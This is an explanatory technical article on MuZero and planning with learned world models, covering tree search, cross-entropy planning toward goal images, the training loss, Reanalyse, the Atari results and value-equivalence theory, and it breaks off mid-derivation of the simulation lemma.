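# MuZero and planning with learned world models: how reliably do they reach a specified goal?

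## What does it mean to plan with a learned model, and when is a plan reliable?

MuZero is a reinforcement learning agent that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced in 2019. It learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Before it acts, it searches through possible futures as a chess program does, but it has to learn how those futures unfold. It does this by learning a world model, a function that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. The prediction may be the next state, the reward, or quantities derived from them. Robots now plan with learned world models too, often toward a goal that a person supplies as a photograph. Because learned predictions can be wrong, it is an open question how reliably such planning reaches the specified goal.

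MuZero's predecessors did not face this problem because they searched using the exact rules of the game, so every position they looked ahead to was one that the moves would really produce. AlphaGo, which beat human players at Go in 2016, also learned from records of human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi without them (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020, *MuZero*). MuZero was not given the rules and planned with a learned model instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that it matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

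### The decision problem

For example, a robot starts in cell 2 of a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 from west to east. Cells 0 and 6 are exits. The robot's state is the cell it is in, and its actions are a step west and a step east. It gets a reward of 1 for leaving by the west exit, 2 for leaving by the east exit, and 0 for any other step.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a starting state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines both planning and learning in terms of MDPs.

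A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. "Always east" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin in every cell. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward by γ:

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, "always east" yields the rewards 0, 0, 0, 2 and a return of 0.9³ × 2 = 1.458, while "always west" yields 0, 1 and a return of 0.9. With γ = 0.5, west is better, with a return of 0.5 against 0.25 for east. The discount is part of the goal, because changing it can change which exit is best even when the exits and rewards stay the same.

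The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. By the Bellman equation, it equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Under "always east" with γ = 0.9, cell 5 has value 2, cell 4 has 1.8, cell 3 has 1.62 and cell 2 has 1.458. A planner that has the value of cell 4 can therefore evaluate cell 2 by searching only two steps ahead, since 0.9² × 1.8 = 1.458. MuZero's search depends on using values in this way to limit how far ahead it must search.

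### Learning with a model and without one

A model-free agent walks the corridor many times and learns which actions turned out well, but not where each step leads. A model-based agent learns where steps lead, at least approximately, and can then simulate actions without taking them. Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to the dynamics of the MDP. A physical robot that has walked to cell 5 must walk back before it can try the west exit, whereas a program with a model can restart from cell 2 as often as its available compute allows. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls experience from the real environment a trajectory and experience from the model a rollout.

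A learned model is attractive for changing goals because it isn't tied to one policy. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a learned model can evaluate other policies, while a value function is bound to the policy that generated its data. For example, the value of 1.62 for cell 3 holds for "always east" and doesn't help in judging a walk west. A record of where each step leads helps in judging both, but only for steps the data cover. A robot that has only ever walked east from cell 2 has no experience of cell 1, so its model can only guess what happens there.

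An agent can plan with its model when it needs to choose an action, or in advance. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe decision-time planning as a computation that outputs a single action for the current state; the agent usually discards the intermediate estimates. Background planning uses simulated experience to improve a stored value function, often long before the agent reaches the states in question, so acting takes only a quick lookup. Dreamer, a family of agents that train a policy on imagined rollouts, uses background planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero among the decision-time planners. MuZero does choose its moves this way, but it also trains its networks on the results of its searches.

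Alver and Precup conclude that background planning does better in the classical, table-based algorithms, and that modern decision-time planners do as well as background planners or better, including when the task changes. Their experiments are small and illustrative. For reliability, the practical difference is how long a model error affects behavior. An error in a decision-time planner distorts the current choice, while an error in a background planner enters the policy and stays there until further training removes it.

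### Two kinds of planner

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the planner in MuZero, grows a tree of possible futures from the current situation. Each simulation starts at the root and follows branches that look good or that the search has barely explored, until it reaches a new leaf. There the model predicts a reward, a value and a policy prior, which marks the actions to try first. The search then passes the result back up the branch. In the corridor, a few simulations would go each way, and if the values to the east came out higher, later simulations would increasingly go east. MuZero runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari, then picks an action with a probability that increases with how often the search visited it.

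The cross-entropy method (CEM) suits actions that are continuous quantities, such as motor speeds. Suppose the robot sets a speed between −1 and 1 cell per step, for five steps. CEM draws many such five-number sequences at random, runs each through the model and scores it by how near the goal it ends. It keeps the best, draws new sequences around them, and repeats. In the first round the average sequence goes nowhere, because as many head west as east. The next round is drawn around the sequences that ended nearest the goal, so its average moves toward the goal. The planner that Tian, Wen and Li (2026) examined in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* draws 300 sequences per round, keeps the 30 best-scoring and runs 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 sequences for each plan.

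Most robots that plan this way execute only the first actions of a plan, then take a new observation and plan again. This is called model predictive control (MPC), or replanning. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, note that planners usually keep the rollout length, the number of steps ahead the model runs for each candidate, short because each extra step takes computation and gives prediction errors more room to build up. But a short rollout limits a CEM planner without a value function more than it limits MuZero. From cell 2, a two-step rollout can get no farther than cell 4. MuZero would use cell 4's value of 1.8 and head east. The CEM planner can only compare how closely cell 4 and the alternatives resemble the goal.

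### Ways to specify a goal

MuZero receives its goal as a reward throughout training. In board games the reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and in Atari it comes from the game's score. MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and the policy produced by search, so the goal shapes everything it learns. A MuZero-style robot in the corridor would learn values that rise toward the east exit and a policy prior that favors moving toward it.

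Suppose the building's owner changes the rewards after training, so that the west exit gives a reward of 2 and the east exit gives none. Oh argues that an agent with a world model can keep its knowledge of the dynamics and change only the reward, and he counts MuZero's model as a world model of this kind. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, are more sceptical of models that learn alongside a reward. They write that predicting rewards makes a model specific to its task, and that a model trained while its agent practises is accurate only in the region the agent's policy covers. The corridor example partly supports them. A model that predicts the next cell still works with the new rewards, but MuZero's latent state, the vector in which it encodes a situation, need not record the cell at all, as long as the model predicts the old rewards, values and policies correctly.

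A goal image avoids rewards altogether. DINO-WM, the system of Zhou and colleagues, learns from recorded trajectories how images change when a robot acts, in the feature space of a pretrained vision network. At test time somebody supplies a picture of the desired outcome. The network encodes the picture as a latent state z_g, and CEM looks for the actions whose predicted final latent state ẑ_T minimises

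C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

This planning cost can be a poor proxy for what the person wants. If both exits have the same door, a photograph of the east one will match the west one nearly as well. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) found such a failure in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. They computed the cost from the simulator's actual outcomes, not predictions, and it still did not usefully rank those outcomes by the cube's distance from its target. This happened with all five model families they tested, so better prediction would not have helped any of them.

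### Three tests of reliability

A planner may deserve trust in one respect and not in another, and it takes different experiments to find out.

The most direct test of a plan is to execute it and compare the outcome with the prediction. Tian and colleagues call a plan genuine if executing it reaches the goal, and adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but executing it does not. If there is a glass partition between cells 4 and 5 and the model does not represent it, "four steps east" is an adversarial plan. Inspecting the prediction cannot replace running the plan. On one navigation task, the predicted cost separated genuine plans from adversarial ones no better than chance.

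A model can be inaccurate and still produce a good plan. Alver and Precup distinguish models that rank policies in their true order from models that reverse it. A corridor model that predicts returns of 3 and 5, when the true returns are 0.9 and 1.458, is badly wrong but still sends the robot east because it ranks the two correctly. A model that is correct in every cell but treats the east exit as locked sends the robot west. Getting the whole ranking right becomes harder as the number of policies grows, and a planner compares thousands of candidates. Planning can also fail when the predictions are correct. *IMWM* (2026) replaces the learned predictor with the environment's true dynamics, keeps the same CEM budget, and finds that the search can still miss every sequence that reaches the goal.

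Replanning makes published success rates harder to interpret. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which check the model's predictions of the future, from closed-loop tests, which use the model to plan and act in a repeated cycle. Users care about closed-loop success, but it may come from frequent correction of mediocre plans. For example, on a maze task in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a small search with replanning succeeded in 89.6% of episodes, compared with 77.1% for a single plan from a search almost five times as large.

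Another test is whether more search ever makes the plan worse. A longer search should help when the rules are exact, but with a learned model it also has more chances to find plans that the model overrates, a failure known as model exploitation. The evidence is mixed. On Push-T, a task of pushing a block into place, the same 2026 study found that a larger search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. On a task of steering through a door in a wall, Tian and colleagues executed the plan after each round of CEM and found that success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30. Comparing two search budgets can therefore show a gain or a loss depending on which two are chosen, so a single comparison cannot establish how more search affects any planner.

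The remaining test is whether planning still works for goals and situations absent from training. The goal can be new while the corridor is familiar, as with the west exit, or the situation can be new while the goal stays the same, as with a box in cell 4. Luo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect trouble in both cases. The guarantee on a model's value estimates weakens as the policy under evaluation departs from the behaviour policy, which collected the data. Experimenters test for this by keeping some tasks out of training. Alrasheed and colleagues trained their models on thirteen robot-arm tasks and kept three others for evaluation, along with further tasks that involve new objects or motions. MuZero's results in Go are evidence about new situations, since a game soon reaches positions that no earlier game contained, but not about new goals, since the reward was always +1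 for a win and −1 for a loss.

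## How does MuZero learn its model and search inside it?

MuZero's world model is a neural network with three parts, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call the representation function h, the dynamics function g and the prediction function f. Training adjusts all three together to improve only the predicted rewards, values and policies. It doesn't require the model to generate the next frame of a video game or the positions of the pieces on a board.

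### The three functions

The representation function turns recent observations into a latent state:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

The superscript counts steps inside the model, so s⁰ is the present. In Go and shogi the input is the last eight board positions. In chess it is the last 100, because the network cannot predict some draws without a long history. In Atari it is the last 32 frames and the 32 actions that led to them.

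The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The prediction function takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value:

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

In the corridor, h would encode what the robot sees in cell 2 as a vector s⁰. Given s⁰ and "east", g might return a reward of 0 and a vector s¹. Given s¹, f might return a probability of 0.7 for going east again and a value of 1.6. To look another step ahead, the search applies g to s¹. The representation function h runs only once per search, on real observations, and g predicts each later latent state from the one before it.

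Schrittwieser and colleagues do not constrain what a latent state means. It need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observation or match the true state of the environment. If the corridor's walls change color at random and the color has no effect on rewards, h can leave it out. The latent state can therefore be much smaller than the input. In Atari, the 32 input frames hold 884,736 numbers, while the latent state is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each square, or 9,216 in all.

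The same freedom makes the model hard to check. Suppose the robot actually takes three steps east. The vector g predicted for that moment, s³, can differ widely from the vector h computes from the new observation, because training never compares the two. They only have to lead to similar rewards, values and policies. An engineer therefore can't read the robot's predicted cell directly from s³.

AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves in that position, and recognize when the game had ended. In MuZero's search tree, the learned model replaces the rules for all three tasks, with one exception. At the root, where the agent is about to make a real move, the environment still supplies the list of legal moves, and MuZero considers only those. It doesn't restrict moves deeper in the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues write in the *Nature*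 version of the paper that the network soon learns to exclude unavailable actions because they never occur in its training data. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

### The search, step by step

In MuZero's search tree, each node holds a latent state and each branch is an action. For every branch, the search stores the number of visits N(s, a), the policy prior P(s, a), the mean value Q(s, a), and the reward and next latent state that g predicted. Each simulation has three stages.

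**Selection.** Starting at the root, the search takes the action with the highest score, moves to the node it leads to, and repeats this until it reaches a branch that it has never followed. The score is

U(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N(s) is the number of visits to the node. Q̄ is the mean value of the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The other term is a bonus for actions that the policy prior favors and the search has seldom tried. Each visit to an action enlarges the divisor 1 + N(s, a) and shrinks that action's bonus, while visits to its siblings raise √N(s) and with it the bonus of the neglected action. The factor c is 1.25 plus a logarithm that grows very slowly, reaching only about 1.29 after 800 visits.

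MuZero has to rescale its values because Atari scores have no common range. It does this using the smallest and largest values found so far in the search tree, so its designers don't have to supply a maximum score for every game.

To expand the tree, the search applies g once to get the new node's reward and latent state, applies f once to get its policy and value, and stores the results. Each simulation therefore calls each function at most once, however deep in the tree it ends.

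**Backup.** The search passes the result back to the root. At each node on the way it adds the rewards predicted below that node to the value of the new leaf, all suitably discounted, and updates the node's running average. For a leaf l steps below the root, the root receives

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

In a two-player game the value changes sign at positions where the opponent is to move.

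The GitHub user ipsec posted a copy of the pseudocode that accompanied the paper (*MuZero pseudocode*), which specifies two details that the formula leaves open. A node's first evaluation counts as a visit, so N(s) is already 1 when the first simulation starts. Otherwise, the bonus would be zero for every action and the prior would have no effect on the first choice. An action the search has not yet tried gets a value score of 0, the bottom of the range.

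### A search worked by hand

Suppose the robot is in cell 2, γ = 0.9, and its network is only half trained. Reaching the east exit from here is worth 1.458 and the west exit 0.9, but the policy prior still favors the worse exit, with 0.6 for west and 0.4 for east. Returns in the corridor lie between 0 and 2, so dividing Q by 2 rescales it to between 0 and 1. In every other node, the network assigns a prior of 0.7 to continuing in the same direction. All of these numbers are invented.

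In the first simulation, west scores 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 and east scores 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.50, so the search tries west. The network predicts a reward of 0 and a value of 0.8 there, and the search passes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 back to the root. West now has a value score of 0.72 / 2 = 0.36, and its bonus has fallen to 1.25 × 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.53, for a total of 0.89. East has only its bonus of 1.25 × 0.4 × √2 = 0.71, so the search goes west again and this time reaches the exit.

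| Simulation | Score of west | Score of east | Path | Predicted at the new leaf | Passed to the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 | west | reward 0, value 0.8 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.707 | west, west | reward 1, value 0 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.866 | east | reward 0, value 1.6 | 1.440 |
| 4 | 0.905 | 1.220 | east, east | reward 0, value 1.8 | 1.458 |
| 5 | 0.964 | 1.097 | east, east, east | reward 0, value 2.0 | 1.458 |

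After two visits to the west, the bonus for the untried east has grown just large enough that the third simulation selects east, by 0.866 to 0.838. The network then predicts a value of 1.6 for cell 3, and east's value keeps it ahead from then on despite its lower prior.

After five simulations, the search has visited west twice and east three times. The search policy, π, is therefore 0.4 for west and 0.6 for east, the reverse of the prior. The search also produces a value for the root, ν, which is 1.16, the average of the network's first estimate, say 1.0, and the five returns in the last column. This is better than 1.0 but well below 1.458, because the two visits to the west lower the average.

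MuZero chooses each action with probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. The robot goes east 60% of the time with T = 1 and 84% of the time with T = 0.25. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the first half of training, 0.5 for the next quarter and 0.25 for the last. In board games, according to the pseudocode, MuZero samples in proportion to visits for the first 30 moves and then plays the most visited move. When generating training games, it also mixes random noise into the prior at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a low probability.

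The search relied on the network's predictions without checking them against the real corridor. If the network had wrongly predicted a value of 0.4 for cell 3 instead of 1.6, the fourth and fifth simulations would have gone west, and the count would have been four to one for the wrong exit. The robot could discover the mistake only by walking east. With T = 1 it would do so on one attempt in five, but with T = 0.25 on fewer than one in 250. Experience is therefore much less likely to correct an error that survives into late training.

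### What the network trains on

While some copies of MuZero play, another process trains the network on their games. The playing copies switch to a newer version of the network every 1,000 training steps. Storage holds the most recent million games for each board game and 125,000 sequences of 200 steps for each Atari game.

To make one training example, MuZero picks a recorded position at time t and encodes the observations up to that point with h. It then applies g five times, using the five actions that the agent really took next. This is called unrolling the model. The network sees none of the later observations, so it has to predict what followed from the latent state and the actions alone. The loss adds up its errors:

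loss = Σₖ₌₀…₅ lᵖ(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) + Σₖ₌₀…₅ lᵛ(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + Σₖ₌₁…₅ lʳ(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

**Policy.** The target π_{t+k} is the share of visits that each action received in the search at time t + k. The error lᵖ is the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between the target and the network's predicted probabilities. In the worked search the target is (0.4, 0.6) and the network predicted (0.6, 0.4), which gives a cross-entropy of 0.754. The minimum for this target is 0.673, which the network reaches only by predicting (0.4, 0.6). Training gradually teaches the network to predict, without searching, the probabilities that the search took several simulations to find.

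**Value.** The target z is an n-step return, made of n observed rewards and the value from a later search:

z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹u_{t+n} + γⁿν_{t+n}

Suppose the robot takes two steps east without a reward, and the search in cell 4 returns a value of 1.7. With n = 2, the target for cell 2 is 0.9² × 1.7 = 1.377, so training raises the prediction from 1.0 toward 1.377. In Atari, n is 10 and γ is 0.997, so the search value from ten steps later is multiplied by about 0.97. If no reward arrives within those ten steps, the target depends entirely on MuZero's own estimate. In board games, the target is the final result of the game and includes no search value.

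The **reward** target u_{t+k} is the reward the environment actually gave. The sum begins at k = 1 because h predicts no reward. Board games need no reward term, since the result comes only at the end and the value already predicts it.

The last term penalises large weights θ in the network to discourage it from memorising its training data. The constant c in this term is small and unrelated to the factor in the selection rule.

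For board games, the value error is the squared difference between the prediction and its target. Atari scores vary too widely for this, since the best possible score in Pong is 21 while Atlantis scores exceed a million and would produce enormous squared errors. For Atari, MuZero compresses the values and predicts a probability for each of the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300. A compressed target of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. In a comment on his blog post *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser (2020) explained that the size of a training update then no longer depends on the size of the score.

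Another reader asked how the policy term can teach the network anything when the network helps produce both the prediction and the target. Schrittwieser answered that the search combines many value estimates, which produces a better policy than the network's first guess. This holds as long as the value estimates are better than chance and the model leads the search to roughly the right situations. The policy target is not checked independently against the environment. Only the observed rewards, which enter the reward and value targets, provide evidence that the network misjudged an action's value.

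Training unrolls the model only along actions that the agent took, so no training example directly corrects what the dynamics function g predicts for actions it did not take. Every target also depends on the reward, so g gets no training signal about the corridor that is separate from the signal about which exit is rewarded.

In MuZero's pseudocode, the prediction made directly from the real observation has a weight of 1 in the loss, and each of the five unrolled steps has a weight of 1/5, so the five steps together count as much as the first prediction.

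### Reanalyse

A recorded game keeps its original search results even after the network has improved. The search in cell 2 gave the target (0.4, 0.6) when the network was half trained, and a better network would give a target closer to (0, 1). Reanalyse (spelled "Reanalyze" in the 2019 paper) goes back to stored positions, reruns the search with the latest network, and trains on the new visit counts. The observations, actions and rewards stay the same, and *MuZero Intuition* describes the result as the same inputs with fresh labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists Reanalyse among the main reasons MuZero-style agents can learn from little data.

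In the 2019 version, fresh search results supplied the policy target in 80% of updates. A DeepMind blog post from December 2020, also by Schrittwieser and colleagues, puts the share of re-planning at 90%. The value target used a recent copy of the network instead of the old search value. The agent also trained on each stored state about twenty times as often as the standard version did. To keep the value function from overfitting, the designers cut the weight of the value error to a quarter and shortened the n-step return from ten steps to five.

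Training on old data can still introduce errors. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) examines how old data affects the policy, reward and value targets. The policy target doesn't depend on what the agent did next, because it comes from a new search at the stored state. The reward target is correct for the action the agent took, but the network cannot learn the reward for an action that never appears in the data. The value target does depend on the old behavior, because it includes the rewards that followed. For example, if the robot once wandered west from cell 2, the rewards from those steps still enter the target for cell 2 after the robot has learned to go east.

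They tested whether this does harm by replacing the five-step return with the value from the new search alone, which removes the old behavior from the target. On 57 Atari games with only 20 million frames per game, the median score fell from 126.6% to 115.3% of the human reference. At least in these games, real rewards from an outdated policy were more useful than the model's value estimate.

In the extreme case, Reanalyse needs no new experience. MuZero Unplugged, a version from the same 2021 paper, learned only from recordings made by DQN, an older model-free agent, with 200 million frames for each of 46 Atari games. It matched or beat DQN in 44 of the games. Its median normalised score was 265%, compared with 156% for the best competing method.

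It did much worse where recordings were scarce. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, with 40 recorded episodes, it scored 343 out of 1,000, while a competing method scored 869. The reported explanation is overfitting of the model and the value function. In Pong with 1% of the data, it scored −16 on a scale from −21 to 21, while a method with deliberately cautious value estimates scored 19. An agent that learns only from recordings cannot test its model by acting, and a model trained on fewer recordings has more room for error.

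*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) names four conditions under which MuZero Unplugged may fail: data that cover too few situations, environments with chance events, a model of the wrong size or form for the data, and too little computation. It replaces the tree search with a single step of the learned model, which it uses to estimate how much better an action is than average. This method beat MuZero Unplugged by 43% on the Atari recordings, and it took one hour to reach a score that MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours to reach. A full search inside the model is therefore not always worth the extra computation when learning from recordings.

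### The original results

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate MuZero for each game, updating its network a million times. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari, both in training and in the final tests. In Atari it searched only on every fourth frame and repeated the chosen action in between.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi with the same number of simulations per move. In Go it was slightly stronger, even though its network was smaller, with 16 blocks of layers instead of 20. The MuZero paper suggests that repeated use of the dynamics function may deepen its analysis of a position. For each board game, 1,000 of Google's TPU chips generated games while 16 more trained the network.

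Atari results use a score on which 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scores 307, the human player 6,952 and MuZero 243,401, which gives MuZero a human-normalized score of 3,659%. The 2019 results across the 57 games were as follows.

| Agent | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
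| R2D2 (model-free) | 37.5 billion | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% |
| LASER (model-free) | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero with Reanalyse | 200 million | 731.1% | 2,168.9% |

MuZero beat R2D2, the previous record holder, in 42 of the 57 games. Its lead in the median score is modest, though it used about half the experience. The margin is much wider at 200 million frames. By 2021 the same group had raised the 200-million-frame median to 1,006.4%, mainly through a better network design and training method rather than a change to the search. In the 2019 paper's tests of different search lengths, longer searches helped far more in Go than in Atari.

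Despite its median of 2,041%, MuZero scored below the human tester in six of the 57 games, according to the individual scores that Schrittwieser and colleagues list in the *Nature* supplement. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human scored 4,753, and 0.4 in Venture, where the human scored 1,188. In Skiing and Solaris it did worse than random play. Montezuma's Revenge is well known for requiring a player to do many things right before the first reward. An agent that has never seen a reward has no experience from which to learn where the rewards are, and searching inside its model can't provide that experience.

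Results also varied between training runs. The supplement reports ten runs on each of five games. In Ms. Pac-Man, scores were fairly steady, averaging 210,060 with a standard deviation of 15,520. In Q*bert, the average was 237,394 and the standard deviation was 193,266. The main results list only 72,276 for Q*bert, with a standard error of 26. That error measures how consistently one trained agent plays, not how much the score would vary if another agent were trained the same way.

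### What the original version assumes

The dynamics function is deterministic, so it returns exactly one next latent state for each latent state and action. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and a step east moves the robot forward four times in five but otherwise leaves it where it was. MuZero's search tree has one branch for both outcomes. The network can still learn the average value of taking the step, but the search cannot plan one continuation for when the robot slips and another for when it doesn't.

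Mild randomness did little harm to MuZero's performance. The standard Atari simulator is deterministic, so MuZero might have been exploiting its predictability. To test this, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on Ms. Pac-Man with "sticky actions", where the simulator ignores the chosen action on 25% of steps and repeats the previous one. Their 2021 paper extended the test to all 57 games at 200 million frames. The median score was 693% with sticky actions and 742% without, while the mean hardly changed. But a repeated button press is a small disturbance that the agent can correct at its next decision, so these results are weak evidence about dice games, traffic or other environments where chance decides what the agent has to deal with.

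MuZero also has no method for games with hidden information, such as poker. It searches a tree of moves from one known position, which suits Go because both players see the whole board. A poker player must reason about cards that only the opponent can see and about what each bet reveals, and such a tree represents neither. The Atari input includes past frames, which helps with a simpler kind of missing information, such as the direction a ball is moving.

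The *Nature* paper leaves several extensions to future work, including continuous actions and environments that change over time. Later versions added some of these, including continuous actions and chance events. The corridor whose owner moves the reward from one exit to the other is an environment that changes over time, and the original training procedure does not prepare MuZero for it.

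## What must a learned model get right for planning to work?

A good way to check MuZero's model is to look at how its errors affect the plan. Some errors leave the plan unchanged, and for the rest, there are theoretical limits on how much reward the plan can lose. Comparing predicted cells with real ones would be the wrong check, because MuZero's training does not require its latent states to record which cell the robot is in.

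### Value equivalence

A planner that computes values uses its model through the Bellman equation. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, define

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

where π chooses the action and the environment supplies the reward r and the next state s′. This is the Bellman operator. It looks one step ahead and uses v to score the state where that step ends. Using a model in place of the environment gives another operator, T̃_π. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

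T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

Many wrong models can pass when the sets of policies and functions are small. Fewer pass as the sets grow, and only an exact model passes for all policies and all functions. Much smaller sets can also rule out every wrong model. A model that passes for two functions also passes for every weighted sum of them, so it is enough to test as many linearly independent functions as there are states, with one policy per action. In the corridor, seven independent functions and the policies "always east" and "always west" would determine the transitions completely.

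The definition is useful when a network is too small to model everything. The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. For example, in a corridor whose walls change color at random, a model fitted this way might use its limited capacity to predict the colors.

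### A wrong model with the right values

Suppose a robot stands at a junction between a pit and a charger. Whichever it enters, it stays there forever. The pit gives no reward and the charger gives 1 per step, so with γ = 0.9 the charger is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. At the junction the robot can wait or go, and neither action gives a reward in itself. The learned model is right about waiting but wrong about going:

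| Result of "go" | Environment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pit | 50% | 28% |
| Still at the junction | 0% | 40% |
| Charger | 50% | 32% |

In the environment, "always go" is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 at the junction. In the model, it is worth 0.9 × (0.4 × 4.5 + 0.32 × 10), which is also 4.5. "Always wait" is worth 0 in both. The model therefore gives the right value to both deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state), and a planner that uses it will correctly choose to go.

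The model does not match the environment for every policy. A policy of tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to go is worth 4.09 in the environment and 3.89 in the model. The match also fails if the reward changes. If the reward came from the pit instead of the charger, "always go" would still be worth 4.5 in the environment, but 3.94 in the model. These numbers are invented, but *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar three-state example, in which a wrong model matches the environment's values for every deterministic policy but not for every random one.

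That paper extends the definition to k steps of lookahead. A model is order-k value equivalent if applying T̃_π k times to v gives the same result as applying T_π k times. In the junction example, if v starts at 0 everywhere, applying the operators for "always go" twice gives the junction a value of 0.45 in the environment and 0.288 in the model, so the model fails at k = 2. Both values approach 4.5 as the operators are applied more times. Any model that passes at k also passes at every multiple of k, and the class of acceptable models can grow for larger multiples.

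In the limit the starting function no longer matters, because repeated lookahead converges to the policy's value from any start. The requirement becomes

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

where ṽ_π is the value of π in the model. Grimm and colleagues call this proper value equivalence. They show that a model with this property for all deterministic policies is sufficient for optimal planning: any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The reason is that some deterministic policy is always optimal in an MDP, and such a model ranks all of them correctly. Without further information about the environment, no weaker requirement of this kind is enough. If the set omits one policy, that policy may be the only optimal one, and the model may undervalue it.

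A model can give every policy its correct value and still get the environment's movement rules wrong. Grimm and colleagues sampled such a model, called properly value equivalent, for a small grid world of four rooms. When they followed the best policy inside the model, the simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid forbids.

The guarantee assumes that the planner finds an optimal policy within the model, which a shallow search may not do. Suppose a search at the junction looks one step ahead and scores the resulting state by its value under the policy "always wait", which makes the junction worth 0. The search then values "go" at 0.9 × 0.32 × 10 = 2.88 and chooses a sure reward of 3 instead, although going is worth 4.5. MuZero's search scores its leaves with learned values, so it can fail in the same way.

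### What the MuZero loss secures

The corridor has five cells where the robot must choose between two actions, so it has 2⁵ = 32 deterministic policies. A video game has far too many to check. MuZero's training data come from its behaviour policy, and the 2021 paper shows what the loss secures for that policy. The proof uses a simplified loss with squared value and reward errors and no policy term, and it treats the values from the search as the network's own. With K unrolled steps, it gives

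C × (expected loss) ≥ ‖v_π − T̃_π^K v_π‖²

Here π is the behaviour policy, and the right-hand side averages the squared error over the states that π visits. This average is zero when K steps of lookahead in the model leave the true values unchanged, and the model is then properly value equivalent for π on those states.

The proof uses the fact that an average of squared errors is at least the square of the average error. The loss therefore limits the gap between the model's predicted rewards and values and the environment's average ones. The proof adds up these gaps over the unrolled steps. The constant C depends on γ, K and the length of the value target. It also depends on an assumption that the largest value error is at most a fixed multiple of the typical one, which rules out large errors in rarely visited states.

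This result is of limited use for planning because it covers only one policy. The optimality guarantee requires covering every deterministic policy, and the search is meant to find something better than the current one. Also, when chance affects the outcome, no model can reduce the squared error to zero, so the left-hand side cannot be used to show that the right-hand side is zero.

To partly remedy the narrow coverage, Grimm and colleagues stored earlier policies with their value functions and trained MuZero's model to predict those values too. Over 500 million frames on the 57 Atari games, this improved the median score by a small but significant amount.

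### The simulation lemma

Few learned models are exactly value equivalent. The standard result on how quickly errors in value grow with errors in a model's predictions is the simulation lemma, which Luo and colleagues trace to Kearns and Singh (2002). Its constants depend on conventions. Here, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model uses the true reward function, and the same policy runs in the environment and in the model. In every state, the environment's and the model's distributions over next states differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event.

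Let V be the true value and V̂ the value in the model. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

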